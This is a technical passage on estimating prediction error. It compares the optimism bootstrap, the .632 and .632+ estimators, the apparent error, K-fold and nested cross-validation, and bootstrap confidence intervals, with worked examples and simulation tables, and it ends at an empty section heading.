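The optimism bootstrap's bias is of order 1/n² for smooth learners, but not for all learners. The first-order derivation assumes that each training case has an influence of order 1/n on the model, including on the model's prediction for that same case. The nearest-neighbour rule violates this assumption, because including a case once in the training set reduces the loss on that case from an average of 0.5 to zero. This happens whatever the value of n, so more data would not help.

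Efron and Tibshirani simulated this problem with 14 cases and five predictors, and with 20 cases and two predictors. Their simulated averages agree closely with the calculation, except for the .632+ estimator.

| Estimate | Calculated | 14 cases | 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | .500 | .500 | .500 |
| Leave-one-out | .500 | .496 | .513 |
| Out-of-bag error | .500 | .491 | .507 |
| Optimism bootstrap | .184 | .172 | .180 |
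| .632 | .316 | .310 | .320 |
| .632+ | .500 | .413 | .439 |

The optimism and .632 bootstraps can also underestimate error when the labels aren't pure noise. In another problem with 20 cases, where the two classes really differed, the nearest-neighbour rule had a true error rate of .418, but the optimism bootstrap estimates averaged .150 and the .632 estimates averaged .268. Martin and Hirschberg (1996) likewise found .632 biased for nearest-neighbour rules, though unbiased for linear discriminants.

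A blog post, R-bloggers' *Part 6*, makes a broader objection. It tested random forests and penalised regressions on 100 cases with 5 to 500 random predictors unrelated to the labels. The AUC should have been about 0.5, but the optimism bootstrap often gave much higher values, especially for the forests. An earlier post, R-bloggers' *Part 5*, had corrected code that mistakenly drew samples without replacement, and the trend remained.

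The author concludes that the method is unsound because the bootstrap sample overlaps the original data, but this overlap need not be harmful. In the smooth case it lowers O by 2a/n compared with the out-of-bag error, and subtracting S corrects for this exactly. The correction fails when the bootstrap model fits its own sample perfectly, because S then cannot fall below the apparent error of the full-sample model. For a learner that memorises its training labels and guesses at random on everything else, the optimism bootstrap gives an AUC of about 0.82. The objection therefore holds for flexible learners such as forests, but not for a regression with ten predictors and 1,000 cases.

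Supporters of the optimism bootstrap accept that it can underestimate overfitting. *Bootstrap Confidence Limits for Bootstrap Overfitting-Corrected Model Performance* (2025) reports that it does so in extremely overfitted models, compared with 100 repeats of 10-fold cross-validation, but argues that the estimated performance is still poor enough to warn the analyst.

### How .632+ chooses its weight

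The weight in the .632 estimator comes from an argument about distance. The apparent error is measured on the training cases themselves, which are at distance zero from the training set. A new case lies some distance from its nearest training case. A case left out of a bootstrap sample lies about 1/0.632 times as far from its nearest neighbour in that sample, because the sample contains only 0.632n distinct cases. If the error rate rises linearly with distance, the gap between the true error and the apparent error is 0.632 times the gap between the out-of-bag error and the apparent error. Efron admitted that this motivation is weak, but the weight is close to the two thirds that the first-order derivation gives for smooth learners.

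For the nearest-neighbour rule with random labels, the error rate is zero at distance zero and 50% at any greater distance, so the straight line is badly wrong. The .632+ estimate replaces it with a curve that levels off at the no-information error rate, the error rate the model would have if the labels had nothing to do with the predictors. If a share p of the cases are positive and the model predicts "positive" for a share q of them, this rate is

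γ = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

Efron and Tibshirani then measure how much of the possible overfitting has occurred:

R = (out-of-bag error − apparent error) / (γ − apparent error).

This relative overfitting rate R (not to be confused with the learning curve) is 0 when the out-of-bag error equals the apparent error, and 1 when it has risen all the way to γ. The weight on the out-of-bag error is

w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368R),

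which rises from 0.632 at R = 0 to 1 at R = 1.

For example, suppose the apparent error is 10%, the out-of-bag error is 30% and γ is 50%. Then R is 0.5 and w is 0.775, so .632+ gives 25.5%, compared with 22.6% for .632. With the nearest-neighbour rule and random labels, the apparent error is zero and the out-of-bag error equals γ. R is therefore 1, all the weight goes to the out-of-bag error, and the estimate is 50%.

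The simulated averages of 0.413 and 0.439 are lower because the analyst has to estimate γ and caps the out-of-bag error at that estimate. For the nearest-neighbour rule, the estimate of γ is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5 and is lower when the classes differ in size. With nine cases of one class and five of the other, it is 0.459. Over random datasets of 14 cases it averages 0.464, so .632+ cannot average 0.5. The cap usually brings individual estimates closer to the truth by removing those above 0.5, but it makes the average too low.

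The extra weight that .632+ gives the out-of-bag error hardly matters for smooth learners with plenty of data. The gap between the out-of-bag error and the apparent error is then 3a/n, so R shrinks like 1/n, and the change from .632 to .632+ shrinks like 1/n². The two estimates therefore have the same first-order bias, −0.104a/n. The correction is mainly for learners that overfit heavily, but even for them it is incomplete when there is a real signal. In the nearest-neighbour problem with a true error rate of .418, .632+ averaged .380 and the out-of-bag error averaged .424.

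Efron and Tibshirani call the reasoning behind the weight little more than a plausibility argument. One of its assumptions is that a case at a given distance from a bootstrap sample is as hard to predict as a case at the same distance from a real training set. The method also needs a no-information error rate. This is natural for classification, but an analyst using another loss has to work out an equivalent.

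### Validating the whole modelling process

Harrell (2017), in *Split-Sample Model Validation*, gives a different reason for preferring resampling to a split. Many analysts choose the predictors by looking at the outcomes, and a slightly different dataset would have led them to choose others. If they do this on the training part of a split, the test score is for just one, which Harrell calls an example model, of the many models they might have obtained. When they repeat the selection on all the data, the deployed model may use different predictors from the one they tested.

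With the bootstrap, the analyst repeats every step that used the outcomes, including the choice of variables, on each bootstrap sample, so the estimate applies to the whole process that produced the deployed model. The variation in the chosen variables between samples also shows how arbitrary the selection was. If the analyst selects the variables once on the full data and only refits their coefficients in each sample, the estimated optimism leaves out the overfitting caused by the selection.

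*A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation* (Efron and Gong, 1983) gives an early example. Its data covered 155 patients with hepatitis, 33 of whom had died, and included 19 predictors. The analysis tested each predictor separately and kept 13. A forward logistic regression reduced these to five, and a second one with a stricter threshold left four: malaise, ascites (fluid in the abdomen), bilirubin and a tissue examination. The final rule misclassified 21 of the 133 patients with complete data on those four predictors, an apparent error of 15.8%.

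Efron and Gong then ran all three steps on each of 500 bootstrap samples. The average optimism was 4.5 percentage points, which raised the estimated error rate to 20.3%. Predicting survival for all 155 patients would give an error rate of 21.3%, although this comparison puts the model at a slight disadvantage because it used a lower threshold for predicting death than one chosen to minimise errors. The selection of predictors was also very unstable. The four in the final model appeared in only 35%, 37%, 48% and 59% of the bootstrap models, and no other predictor appeared in more than half. A single split would have produced just one more list of predictors, without showing how easily the list could change.

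The course notes use the same approach to decide whether variable selection is worthwhile. In their example, the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes is 0.50 for the full model and 0.47 for the stepwise model. Subtracting the estimated optimism, 0.06 for the full model and 0.05 for the stepwise model, gives corrected values of 0.44 and 0.42. The stepwise model overfits slightly less but loses more by dropping weak predictors that carry some information.

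Harrell considers a split unstable with fewer than about 20,000 subjects, though this threshold is somewhat lower when the signal is strong, and sees an advantage in splitting only when another researcher holds the test data. Harrell says that repeated cross-validation also validates the modelling process, but that it takes about 100 repeats of 10-fold cross-validation, or 1,000 training runs, to match the bootstrap. The bootstrap models can also be used to calculate an interval for the corrected score. If some step can't run automatically, for instance because an expert looked at graphs and dropped implausible predictors, neither the bootstrap nor cross-validation can repeat it.

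Tuning by cross-validation raises a further problem, because a bootstrap sample contains copies of cases. In 10-fold cross-validation inside a bootstrap sample, about 59% of the held-out cases have a copy in the training folds. A flexible model can memorise those cases, so the tuning favours more flexible settings than it would on the original data. The bootstrap then evaluates a different process from the one that produced the deployed model. Keeping all copies of a case in the same fold prevents this.

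## The case for reusing the training data

The optimism bootstrap corrects the apparent error by retraining the model many times. For many learners with plenty of data, the apparent error may need no correction. *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Estimate Out-of-sample Model Performance?*, the retitled final version of a 2024 paper by Iyengar, Lam and Wang, proves that K-fold cross-validation with a fixed number of folds never has a bias of smaller order than the apparent error. It also proves that the usual K-fold confidence interval is never asymptotically more reliable. The apparent error needs only the one training run that produces the deployed model.

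Their theorems assume independent cases, a fixed number of predictors and a smooth loss. They also assume that removing one training case changes the predictions on new cases by less than order 1/√n.

### Random and systematic error

A model trained on n cases makes different predictions from the model the same procedure would produce with unlimited data. If the typical difference shrinks like n^(−γ), the learner has rate γ. Part of the difference is random variation between models trained on different datasets, which shrinks like n^(−γ_v). The rest is the systematic gap between the average of those models and the unlimited-data model, which shrinks like n^(−γ_b). The part that shrinks more slowly dominates, so γ is the smaller of γ_v and γ_b. For smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, γ and γ_v are both 1/2.

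Nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts the average outcome of the k closest training cases, has both random and systematic error. The random error is about σ/√k, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The systematic error arises because the neighbours lie some distance from the point being predicted, where the true function has a different value, so averaging them flattens peaks and fills in valleys. With n training cases and d predictors, this error shrinks like (k/n)^(1/d) if the true function has no sudden jumps.

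Flattening raises the loss on training cases about as much as on new cases, so the apparent error already includes that increase. However, each training case is one of its own k neighbours, which pulls the prediction towards its own outcome. Without flattening, the average squared error is σ²(1 − 1/k) on training cases and σ²(1 + 1/k) on new ones. The optimism is the difference between them, 2σ²/k, and it does not depend on the flattening.

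K-fold cross-validation trains on fewer cases, which makes both parts of the error larger. Its bias therefore depends on γ, the slower rate.

| Estimate | Direction of bias | Order of bias | Smooth parametric model | Nearest neighbours, k = n^(2/3), d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent error | Too low | n^(−2γ_v) | 1/n | n^(−2/3) |
| K-fold | Too high | n^(−2γ)/K | 1/n | n^(−1/6) |
| Leave-one-out | Too high | Below 1/n | 1/n² | Below 1/n |

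The exponents double because the extra risk is quadratic in the prediction error. Since γ is at most γ_v, the K-fold bias never shrinks faster than the bias of the apparent error.

### Why the threshold is 1/4

Iyengar and colleagues study 90% intervals formed by the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the n losses divided by √n. The interval's width therefore shrinks like n^(−1/2), while the K-fold bias shrinks like n^(−2γ). These rates are equal when γ = 1/4. For any smaller γ, the bias exceeds the width once n is large enough, and the interval almost never contains the risk of the full-sample model.

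The apparent error's interval is asymptotically correct if γ_v is above 1/4, even when γ is below 1/4. The leave-one-out interval is correct at every rate the assumptions allow.

A power-law learning curve makes this concrete. Suppose that

R(n) = R(∞) + b n^(−α), with α = 2γ.

Training on a share p of the data then gives a bias of

R(pn) − R(n) = b n^(−α) (p^(−α) − 1).

With 5-fold cross-validation, p is 0.8, so the bias is 25% of the excess risk b n^(−α) when α = 1 and 6.9% when α = 0.3. With b = 1 and 10,000 cases, the excess risk is 0.0001 for α = 1 and 0.063 for α = 0.3, so the biases are 0.000025 and 0.0044. The slower learner (α = 0.3) has the larger bias because its excess risk is so much larger.

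The table compares these biases with the standard error, for losses with a standard deviation of 1.

| Cases | Bias in standard errors, α = 1 | Bias in standard errors, α = 0.3 | Coverage of a 90% interval, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.17 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.44 | 87% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00025 | 1.1 | 71% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.000025 | 2.8 | 13% |

The threshold determines whether the interval eventually fails as the number of cases grows, but not how many cases that takes. In this example, the 5-fold interval is still nearly correct with 10,000 cases. It would fail with fewer cases if b were larger or the losses were less noisy.

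Rates below 1/4 are common in theory. An earlier version of the paper by Iyengar and colleagues cites a classical lower bound for regression functions known only to have a limited slope. In the worst case, no learner can then have a rate above 1/(2 + d) with d predictors, which is 1/4 with two predictors, 1/6 with four and 1/12 with ten. Learners that exploit extra smoothness in the true function can do better.

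### The simulations

Iyengar and colleagues tested the theory on 500 simulated datasets per setting. In the regression task, the outcome was a linear function of ten predictors plus noise with variance 1. In the portfolio task, the model used five predictors to divide money among five assets, and its loss measured the average result in the worst 20% of outcomes. The table gives the coverage of nominal 90% intervals at 9,600 cases, with the bias of the estimate in brackets.

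| Task and learner | Apparent error | 5-fold | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, random forest | .85 (−110) | .42 (+280) | .90 (+20) |
| Regression, about 900 neighbours | .88 (−20) | .61 (+280) | .88 (+10) |
| Portfolio, about 30 neighbours | .00 (−1.11) | .66 (+0.03) | .89 (0.00) |

The first two rows fit the theory well. For the forest, 5-fold coverage fell from .66 with 2,400 cases to .42 with 9,600, and to .34 with 19,200 in a run of 200 datasets. Using 20 folds with 19,200 cases raised coverage only to .45.

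They estimated the true risk of each model from 10,000 further test cases. With n = 9,600, this benchmark is about as noisy as the estimates being checked, and that noise alone should lower the coverage of a perfect 90% interval to about 76%. The reported coverages of .85 and .90 are higher, so the benchmark may have been more precise than they describe. The difference between .42 and .85 is too large to be explained by noise in the benchmark.

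A test on puma32H, a public dataset with a million cases, gave smaller differences. For nearest neighbours trained on 10,000 cases, the apparent error's interval covered the risk in 94 of 100 repetitions, and the 5-fold cross-validation interval covered it in 91. With 40,000 training cases, the counts were 90 and 81.

Widening the intervals only delays the loss of coverage as the number of cases grows. Nested cross-validation, which Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani designed to allow for the dependence between folds, widens the interval by at most a factor of √K. Because the bias shrinks more slowly than the interval, a fixed factor can't compensate for the bias once there are enough cases. For the forest, nested 5-fold coverage fell from .81 with 10,000 cases to .47 with 300,000, while the apparent error's coverage was .88 at both sizes.

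Other work also finds K-fold intervals unreliable, though not always because of bias. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) tested 5-fold cross-validation with logistic regression, random forests and decision trees on 1,833 datasets, and found that nominal 95% intervals had an average coverage of 55%. Those intervals used cross-validation standard errors. Using the standard deviation of the fold scores, without dividing by √K, raised coverage to about 87%. *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026) proves that dependence between folds can reduce accuracy even for very simple learners. Neither finding implies that the apparent error would be more reliable.

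### Why the apparent error did well for the forest

Each of the forest's 50 trees trained on only n^0.4 cases, about 39 of the 9,600. Together the trees made about 1,950 draws, so no tree used about 82% of the training cases. For those cases, the apparent error effectively measures performance on unseen data, so its near lack of bias is unsurprising.

Common random forest software gives each tree a bootstrap sample of n cases, so each training case appears in about 63% of the trees, and fully grown trees fit the cases they were trained on almost perfectly. Iyengar and colleagues give γ_v = (1 − β)/2 for forests whose trees each train on n^β cases, which exceeds 1/4 only when β is below 1/2. A standard forest has β = 1, so their result doesn't justify using its apparent error.

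The regression task also has very little noise, with a variance of 1, while the 5-fold bias alone is 280 for both the forest and the nearest-neighbour rule. Almost all of their error comes from approximating a steep linear function with local averages, which affects training cases and new cases alike. With 900 neighbours, each training case has only about 0.1% of the weight in its own prediction, so there is little optimism. If the outcomes were noisy, the same learners would have a larger random error and therefore more optimism.

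### Equal orders can hide large differences

In theory, the apparent error and 5-fold cross-validation have biases of the same order in the portfolio task, n^(−1/4). But the apparent error's bias was about 38 times as large, and its interval never covered the true risk, while the 5-fold interval covered it 66% of the time. The claim that cross-validation "never outperforms" the apparent error therefore holds for the order of the bias but not for its size.

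A simple calculation gives almost the same ratio. If a learner's excess risk comes entirely from random error, the apparent error is too low by about twice the excess. With 5-fold cross-validation, the bias is only (1.25^α − 1) times the excess. The ratio of the two biases is

2 / (1.25^α − 1),

which is 8 for α = 1, 29 for α = 0.3 and 35 for α = 0.25, the value for the portfolio task. (The close match is partly luck, since that learner also has some systematic error.) A slow rate therefore favours the apparent error only if it comes from systematic error. If it comes from random error, it makes the apparent error look even worse beside K-fold.

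For smooth parametric models, the apparent error is off by 2a/n and 10-fold cross-validation by a/(9n), one-eighteenth as much. Ridge regression is such a model, yet the simulations seem to show less bias in the apparent error than in cross-validation. With 600 cases, the apparent error was too low by 0.04 and 2-fold cross-validation was too high by 0.34. The first-order formulas, with a = 11 for ten slopes and an intercept, give 0.04 and 0.02.

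The large 2-fold bias comes from the ridge penalty, which shrinks each slope towards zero by roughly the slope divided by n. The data generator draws the slopes uniformly between 0 and 100, so the squares of the ten slopes sum to about 33,000 on average. The shrinkage adds about 33,000/n² to the risk, or 0.37 with 300 cases and 0.09 with 600. When this and the higher-order terms are included, the 2-fold bias should be about 0.34, as reported. This second-order effect is large because the slopes are so large compared with the noise.

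The published 5-fold results for ridge also look wrong. The biases of 0.08, 0.02 and 0.01 with 1,200, 2,400 and 4,800 cases are identical to the 2-fold biases, and the coverages are identical too at 1,200 and 4,800. By the same calculation, the 5-fold bias should be about 0.016 with 1,200 cases and 0.0045 with 2,400, and the bias of the apparent error should be 0.019 and 0.009. Five-fold cross-validation is then slightly less biased than the apparent error at 1,200 cases and about half as biased at 2,400, and its advantage grows towards the factor of 8 as n increases.

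The July 2024 version of the paper included another experiment, on choosing how much stock to order before demand is known, and the better method again depended on the learner. With 500 cases, Iyengar and colleagues found that the apparent error was too low by 0.08 for nearest neighbours and 0.03 for a linear rule, while 5-fold cross-validation was too high by 0.02 for both. For a forest, the apparent error was too low by 0.13 and 5-fold was too high by 0.51.

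### Models that fit their training data perfectly

The apparent error is useless for a learner that always fits its training cases perfectly, such as the nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1. In regression, that rule has an apparent error of zero, but its risk is 2σ², ignoring the bias from flattening. The interval around the apparent error has zero width because all n losses are zero.

Iyengar and colleagues prove that the apparent error's interval is valid only if removing a training case changes that case's own prediction by less than order 1/√n. In k-nearest neighbours, a case has a weight of 1/k in its own prediction, so k must grow faster than √n. With k = 1, removing the case replaces its own outcome with a neighbour's, and the change does not shrink as n grows. Large neural networks trained until they reproduce every label fail the condition in the same way.

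An analyst who sets k or the size of each tree's sample can check the condition in advance. For other learners, the direct check is to remove some cases, retrain and compare the predictions, which requires most of the work of cross-validation.

The apparent error can be useless even when the model doesn't fit the training data perfectly. In ridge regressions with 300 cases and 200 predictors, the apparent error was too low by 21.6 and the 5-fold cross-validation estimate was too high by 48.7. Neither estimate's interval covered the true risk in any of 100 repetitions. The leave-one-out estimate was too high by only 0.4, but its interval covered the true risk just 59% of the time.

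Reusing data between the stages of a model can be just as harmful. *Pre-validation Revisited* (2025) studies models in which one stage's predictions become a predictor in the next. When both stages simply used the same cases, the estimated error was 79% below the error on new cases. Pre-validation, which makes each case's first-stage prediction with a model trained without that case, reduced this shortfall to 1.3%. When the second stage also included other predictors, the shortfall with pre-validation was 14.5%.

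The apparent error is also a poor criterion for choosing between models, even if it estimates each model's risk well. It is always lowest for a ridge penalty of zero, and for the largest of several nested models, because those fit the training data best. Iyengar and colleagues limit their recommendation to estimating the performance of a given model. They accept that K-fold may be preferable when the stakes are high, because it errs on the pessimistic side.

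### Correcting the apparent error with a formula

Akaike's criterion and the network information criterion correct the apparent error with a formula, so the analyst doesn't have to retrain the model. For least squares, the corresponding correction adds 2σ²d/n, where d is the number of parameters. In the ten-predictor regression with 100 cases, this raises the apparent error from 0.900 to 1.100, which is 0.012 below the true risk of 1.112. The estimate from 10-fold cross-validation is off by slightly more and needs ten more training runs.

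Generalized cross-validation requires no splitting, despite its name. It divides the apparent error by (1 − d/n)² instead of adding 2σ²d/n, which gives 1.111. The difference between the two formulas is much larger with 50 predictors, where the apparent error is 0.50 and the true risk is 2.02. Adding 2σ²d/n then gives only 1.50, while generalized cross-validation gives 2.00 and ten-fold cross-validation averages 2.28.

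These corrections assume that the analyst trains and evaluates the model with the same loss, but in many decisions the two losses differ. For example, a shop might fit a demand forecast by least squares but care about the cost of unsold stock and missed sales. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) extend Akaike's approach to such problems in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*. They estimate the expected cost averaged over training samples, not the cost of one fitted policy.

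The correction uses reasoning similar to that for the parametric optimism. Including a case in the training data moves the parameters by about 1/n times a vector called the case's influence, which the analyst can calculate from the gradient and curvature of the training loss. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the decision cost gives the approximate change in the cost on that case. The average reduction over all cases estimates the optimism. If the training loss and the decision cost are the same, the result is again 2a/n. The method avoids solving the optimization problem again for every fold.

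An analytic correction needs a smooth training problem with a single solution, many more cases than parameters, and a correct account of how the analyst built the model. Trees have no gradient to differentiate, and networks with redundant parameters have no invertible curvature matrix. If the analyst chose ten predictors out of 50, a correction with d = 10 also ignores any overfitting from that choice, whereas the bootstrap and cross-validation can include it.

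A small change to the training method can invalidate a formula for estimating risk. In high-dimensional least squares, analysts often stop gradient descent before it reaches the minimum to limit overfitting. *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (Patil, Wu and Tibshirani, 2024) proves that generalized cross-validation then generally converges to the wrong value, even when the linear model is correct and the predictors are uncorrelated with equal variances. Leave-one-out cross-validation, however, converges to the true risk at every stopping time.

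## Whether the target is one model or a learning procedure

The hospital wants the population risk of the one model it deploys, while a researcher who compares learning methods wants R(100). An estimate has the same bias for both targets. But the hospital's model may be better or worse than average, and even an unbiased estimate may not reflect the difference.

In the ten-predictor regression with 100 cases, R(100) is 1.112, and the risks of individual full-sample models vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.054. Ideally, the estimate would be higher for an analyst who happened to get a poor model, but with least squares it is hardly any higher.

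### Why the estimate does not follow a least-squares model

Bates and colleagues prove this for a correct linear model with normal noise of constant variance. Adding a linear function of the predictors to every outcome shifts the fitted slopes in every fold by that function's coefficients, so the held-out errors stay the same. For a given table of predictors, the cross-validation estimate therefore depends only on the residuals of the full-sample fit. The risk of the full-sample model depends only on how far its slopes are from the true ones. In this setting the fitted slopes and the residuals are independent, so the estimate and the risk are independent.

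An analyst could cross-validate on the outcomes of 100 other patients with the same predictor values and get an equally good estimate of the first model's risk. The proof also applies to a single split followed by a refit, the out-of-bag error, the .632 estimate, and the formula that adds 2σ²d/n to the apparent error.

The estimate and the risk can still be slightly correlated across datasets, because the predictors affect both. In the ten-predictor regression, differences in the predictors alone would give the risk a standard deviation of only 0.006, so the correlation cannot exceed about 0.1. In a simulation with 100 cases and 20 predictors, Bates and colleagues found a correlation below 0.01.

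In the ten-predictor example, the choice of target makes little practical difference. The leave-one-out estimate has a root mean squared error of about 0.167 as an estimate of R(100) and about 0.175 as an estimate of the individual model's risk. With a fixed number of predictors, the relative difference between these errors disappears as n grows, because the models' risks vary around R(n) by an amount of order 1/n, while the noise in the estimate is of order 1/√n. If the number of predictors grows in proportion to n, both the variation in risk and the noise shrink like 1/√n, so the relative difference remains.

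In one simulation of ridge regression with a heavy penalty, the correlation between the estimate and the model's risk reached about 15%. For logistic regression, the correlation was small but larger than for least squares.

A score on fresh cases tracks the risk of the model it tests. For the regression trained on 80 cases, the correlation between its test score and its risk is 0.19 with 20 test cases and 0.97 with 10,000. The score does not track the risk of a model refitted on all the data.

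### Why the held-out losses are dependent

The standard error of the ordinary K-fold interval assumes that the n held-out losses are independent. But the same model makes the predictions for all patients in a fold, so if that model is poor, their losses all tend to be high. Losses for patients in different folds are also dependent, because their models share most of their training cases and each patient is in the training set of the other's model.

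The covariance between two losses is small, of order 1/n, but there are many pairs of losses (100 losses form 4,950 pairs). The variance of the average loss is roughly the variance of one loss divided by n, plus the average covariance between two losses. Both terms are of order 1/n, so the covariances can make up a substantial share of the variance however large n is.

O'Connell and Speiser divide the variance into an evaluation part and a training part. When a case is held out, it contributes its own loss, which is high if the case is hard to predict. When it is in a training set, it makes the model slightly better or worse at predicting everyone else. Let V be the variance of the evaluation effect across cases, T the variance of the training effect (multiplied by the training size) and C the covariance between the two. To first order, the variance of the K-fold estimate is

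(V + T + 2C)/n.

The ordinary standard error accounts only for V/n and omits (T + 2C)/n. When the omitted part is positive, the interval for R(n) is too narrow, which is usually a problem. The omitted part can also be negative if the cases that are hardest to predict also improve the model most.

When the analyst trains and scores with the same smooth loss, T and C tend to zero, because the population risk is flat at its minimum. They may not tend to zero if the two losses differ. O'Connell and Speiser simulated a kernel smoother, which predicts by averaging nearby outcomes, and scored it with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The training terms made up 45% of the first-order variance, so a nominal 90% interval that left them out would miss its target about 22% of the time.

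Nadeau and Bengio's correction for repeated random splits assumes that the correlation between the scores from two splits equals the share of the data used for testing. O'Connell and Speiser show that the correction is accurate to first order when the training terms are zero. Otherwise, with 80/20 splits, it omits a term of about (0.94T + 2.5C)/n from the variance, and this term can be positive or negative.

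The spread of results across repeats of K-fold cross-validation reflects only the random assignment of cases to folds. It leaves out the variation between one sample of patients and another, which is normally much larger.

### Undercoverage and nested cross-validation

The ordinary interval can be too narrow in small samples. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 cases with 1,000 predictors, only four of which mattered, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many slopes to zero. Nominal 90% intervals missed the true risk 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

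Even for ordinary least squares, the intervals undercover somewhat. In the ten-predictor regression, the ordinary standard error for leave-one-out is about 0.158, compared with actual errors of 0.167 around R(100) and 0.175 around the individual model's risk. By the normal approximation, a 90% interval would miss R(100) about 12% of the time and the individual model's risk about 14% of the time. Bates and colleagues found a miss rate of about 15% in a linear model with the same ratio of cases to predictors. The training and scoring losses are the same here, so the shortfall comes from higher-order terms and fades as n grows.

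Their remedy, nested cross-validation, measures the error of cross-validation directly. With ten folds, it works as follows:

1. Set one fold aside and run cross-validation within the other nine.
2. Train a model on all nine folds and score it on the fold set aside.
3. Square the difference between the cross-validation estimate and this score.
4. Subtract the noise variance of the score, which is the variance of the losses in the fold divided by their number.

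The average over all folds and many random assignments (Bates and colleagues used 200) estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation. After a small adjustment for sample size, its square root replaces the ordinary standard error. Because step 2 scores an actual model, this is the error around an individual model's risk. Bates and colleagues did not know how to get a similar estimate for R(n).

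The same training runs can be used to correct first-order bias. The inner models train on 80% of the data, and the models in ordinary 10-fold cross-validation train on 90%. The difference between their average scores estimates how far the learning curve falls between these two sizes, and the 1/n formula extrapolates the fall to 100%.

The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals missed each target. The first figure in each cell is for the risk of the full-sample model and the second is for R(n).

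| Problem | Ordinary 10-fold | Nested | 80/20 split, then refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 100 cases, 20 predictors | 18%, 17% | 8%, 7% | 13%, 11% |
| Penalised logistic regression, 90 cases, 1,000 correlated predictors | 30%, 31% | 13%, 16% | 19%, 18% |
| Penalised linear regression, 100 cases, 500 predictors | 27%, 30% | 5%, 8% | 15%, 17% |
| Crime rates of US communities, 50 cases, 99 predictors | 24%, 24% | 14%, 12% | 34%, 38% |

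Nested cross-validation was much closer to 10% in most of these problems. Its intervals were 1.2 to 2.8 times as wide as the ordinary ones, and it needed about 1,000 times as many training runs. The choice of target made much less difference than the choice of method. In both simulations with a penalty, the ordinary intervals missed R(n) slightly more often than they missed the individual model's risk, so the least-squares result does not fully extend to penalised models.

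### Why the training effect cancels for one model

The optimism bootstrap also needs a confidence interval, and *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (Takano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) shows that the right one depends on the target. To first order, the corrected estimate equals the limiting risk plus two random effects. The training effect arises because a sample can produce a better or worse model than usual, and the evaluation effect arises because the cases in that sample can be easier or harder to predict than usual.

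The risk of the full-sample model contains the same training effect as the estimate, since both are for the same model. Subtracting the risk from the estimate cancels this effect and leaves only the evaluation effect. R(n) averages over all possible training samples, so it contains neither effect, and subtracting it from the estimate leaves both in the error.

The same cancellation applies to K-fold cross-validation. Its error variance is about V/n when it estimates the full-sample model's risk and about (V + T + 2C)/n when it estimates R(n). For a regular learner with plenty of data, the ordinary K-fold standard error is therefore right for the risk of the full-sample model but can be wrong for the risk of the procedure.

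This is compatible with the finding that cross-validation doesn't follow the individual model. Least squares scored by squared error has no first-order training effect, so all the variation in the model's risk is of higher order, and the estimate doesn't capture it. When the training and scoring losses differ, there can be a first-order effect, which the estimate captures.

Unpenalised logistic regression scored by log loss is like least squares in this respect. Maximum likelihood minimises log loss, so small errors in the coefficients have no first-order effect on the risk, even if the logistic model is wrong. The errors around the two targets therefore have the same first-order distribution, so one interval works for both. With the Brier score, the two distributions are the same to first order if the logistic model is correct, but they can differ if it is wrong.

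The targets differ most for the calibration slope, which is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's predicted log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme. On its own training data, an unpenalised logistic regression always has a slope of exactly 1, so the training and evaluation effects must cancel in the estimate. The corrected estimate therefore varies very little between samples, even though the slopes of individual models on new patients vary considerably.

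### Bootstrap intervals and their coverage

Takano and colleagues derive an interval for the full-sample model that needs no training runs beyond those of the optimism bootstrap itself. With A again the apparent error, and S_b and O_b the scores of a single bootstrap model b on its own sample and on the original data, the analyst computes

A + O_b − S_b

for every sample and takes the middle 95% of the values. This is the optimism error bootstrap. A more expensive version, the nested error bootstrap, also re-estimates the optimism within each bootstrap sample. With 1,000 outer samples and 100 inner ones, it needs about 100,000 training runs.

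An older method, the two-stage bootstrap, repeats the whole optimism correction in each bootstrap sample and uses the spread of the corrected estimates. This spread includes both the training and evaluation effects, so it suits the procedure's average performance.

Takano and colleagues compared the methods on data from GUSTO-I, a trial of treatments for heart attacks. The data covered 2,188 patients, 135 of whom died within 30 days. The larger of the two models had 17 predictors.

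| Measure | Corrected estimate | Nested error bootstrap, 95% | Two-stage bootstrap, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.811 | 0.776 to 0.848 | 0.783 to 0.856 |
| Calibration slope | 0.901 | 0.755 to 1.053 | 0.877 to 0.924 |

The intervals for the AUC are similar, but the two-stage interval for the calibration slope is less than a sixth as wide as the other. An analyst who took the narrower interval as one for the fitted model would conclude that the model's predictions were almost certainly too extreme, but the wider interval includes the ideal slope of 1.

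Takano and colleagues then simulated 70 scenarios with 1,000 datasets each, using the risk or calibration of the full-sample model as the target. With at least ten deaths (or other events) per predictor, both error bootstraps generally had coverage close to the nominal 95%. In the synthetic scenarios with 40 events per predictor, coverage for the calibration slope and intercept ranged from 93.3% to 95.5% with the nested version and from 89.9% to 95.3% with the one that needs less computation.

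The two-stage bootstrap did worse for calibration as the data increased, because its intervals shrink faster than the variation between models. Its coverage fell to about 15–20% with 40 events per predictor. For the AUC, the Brier score and log loss, the differences between the methods became small as the number of events grew.

The version that needs less computation has its own weakness in small samples. Its median interval for the AUC was 90% as wide as the nested version's with ten events per predictor, but only 77% as wide with one. With one event per predictor, up to a fifth of the datasets in some scenarios produced no usable interval. The simulations covered only unpenalised logistic regression with predictors fixed in advance, and Takano and colleagues warn that penalties, tuning and variable selection may change the theory.

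### Choosing an interval

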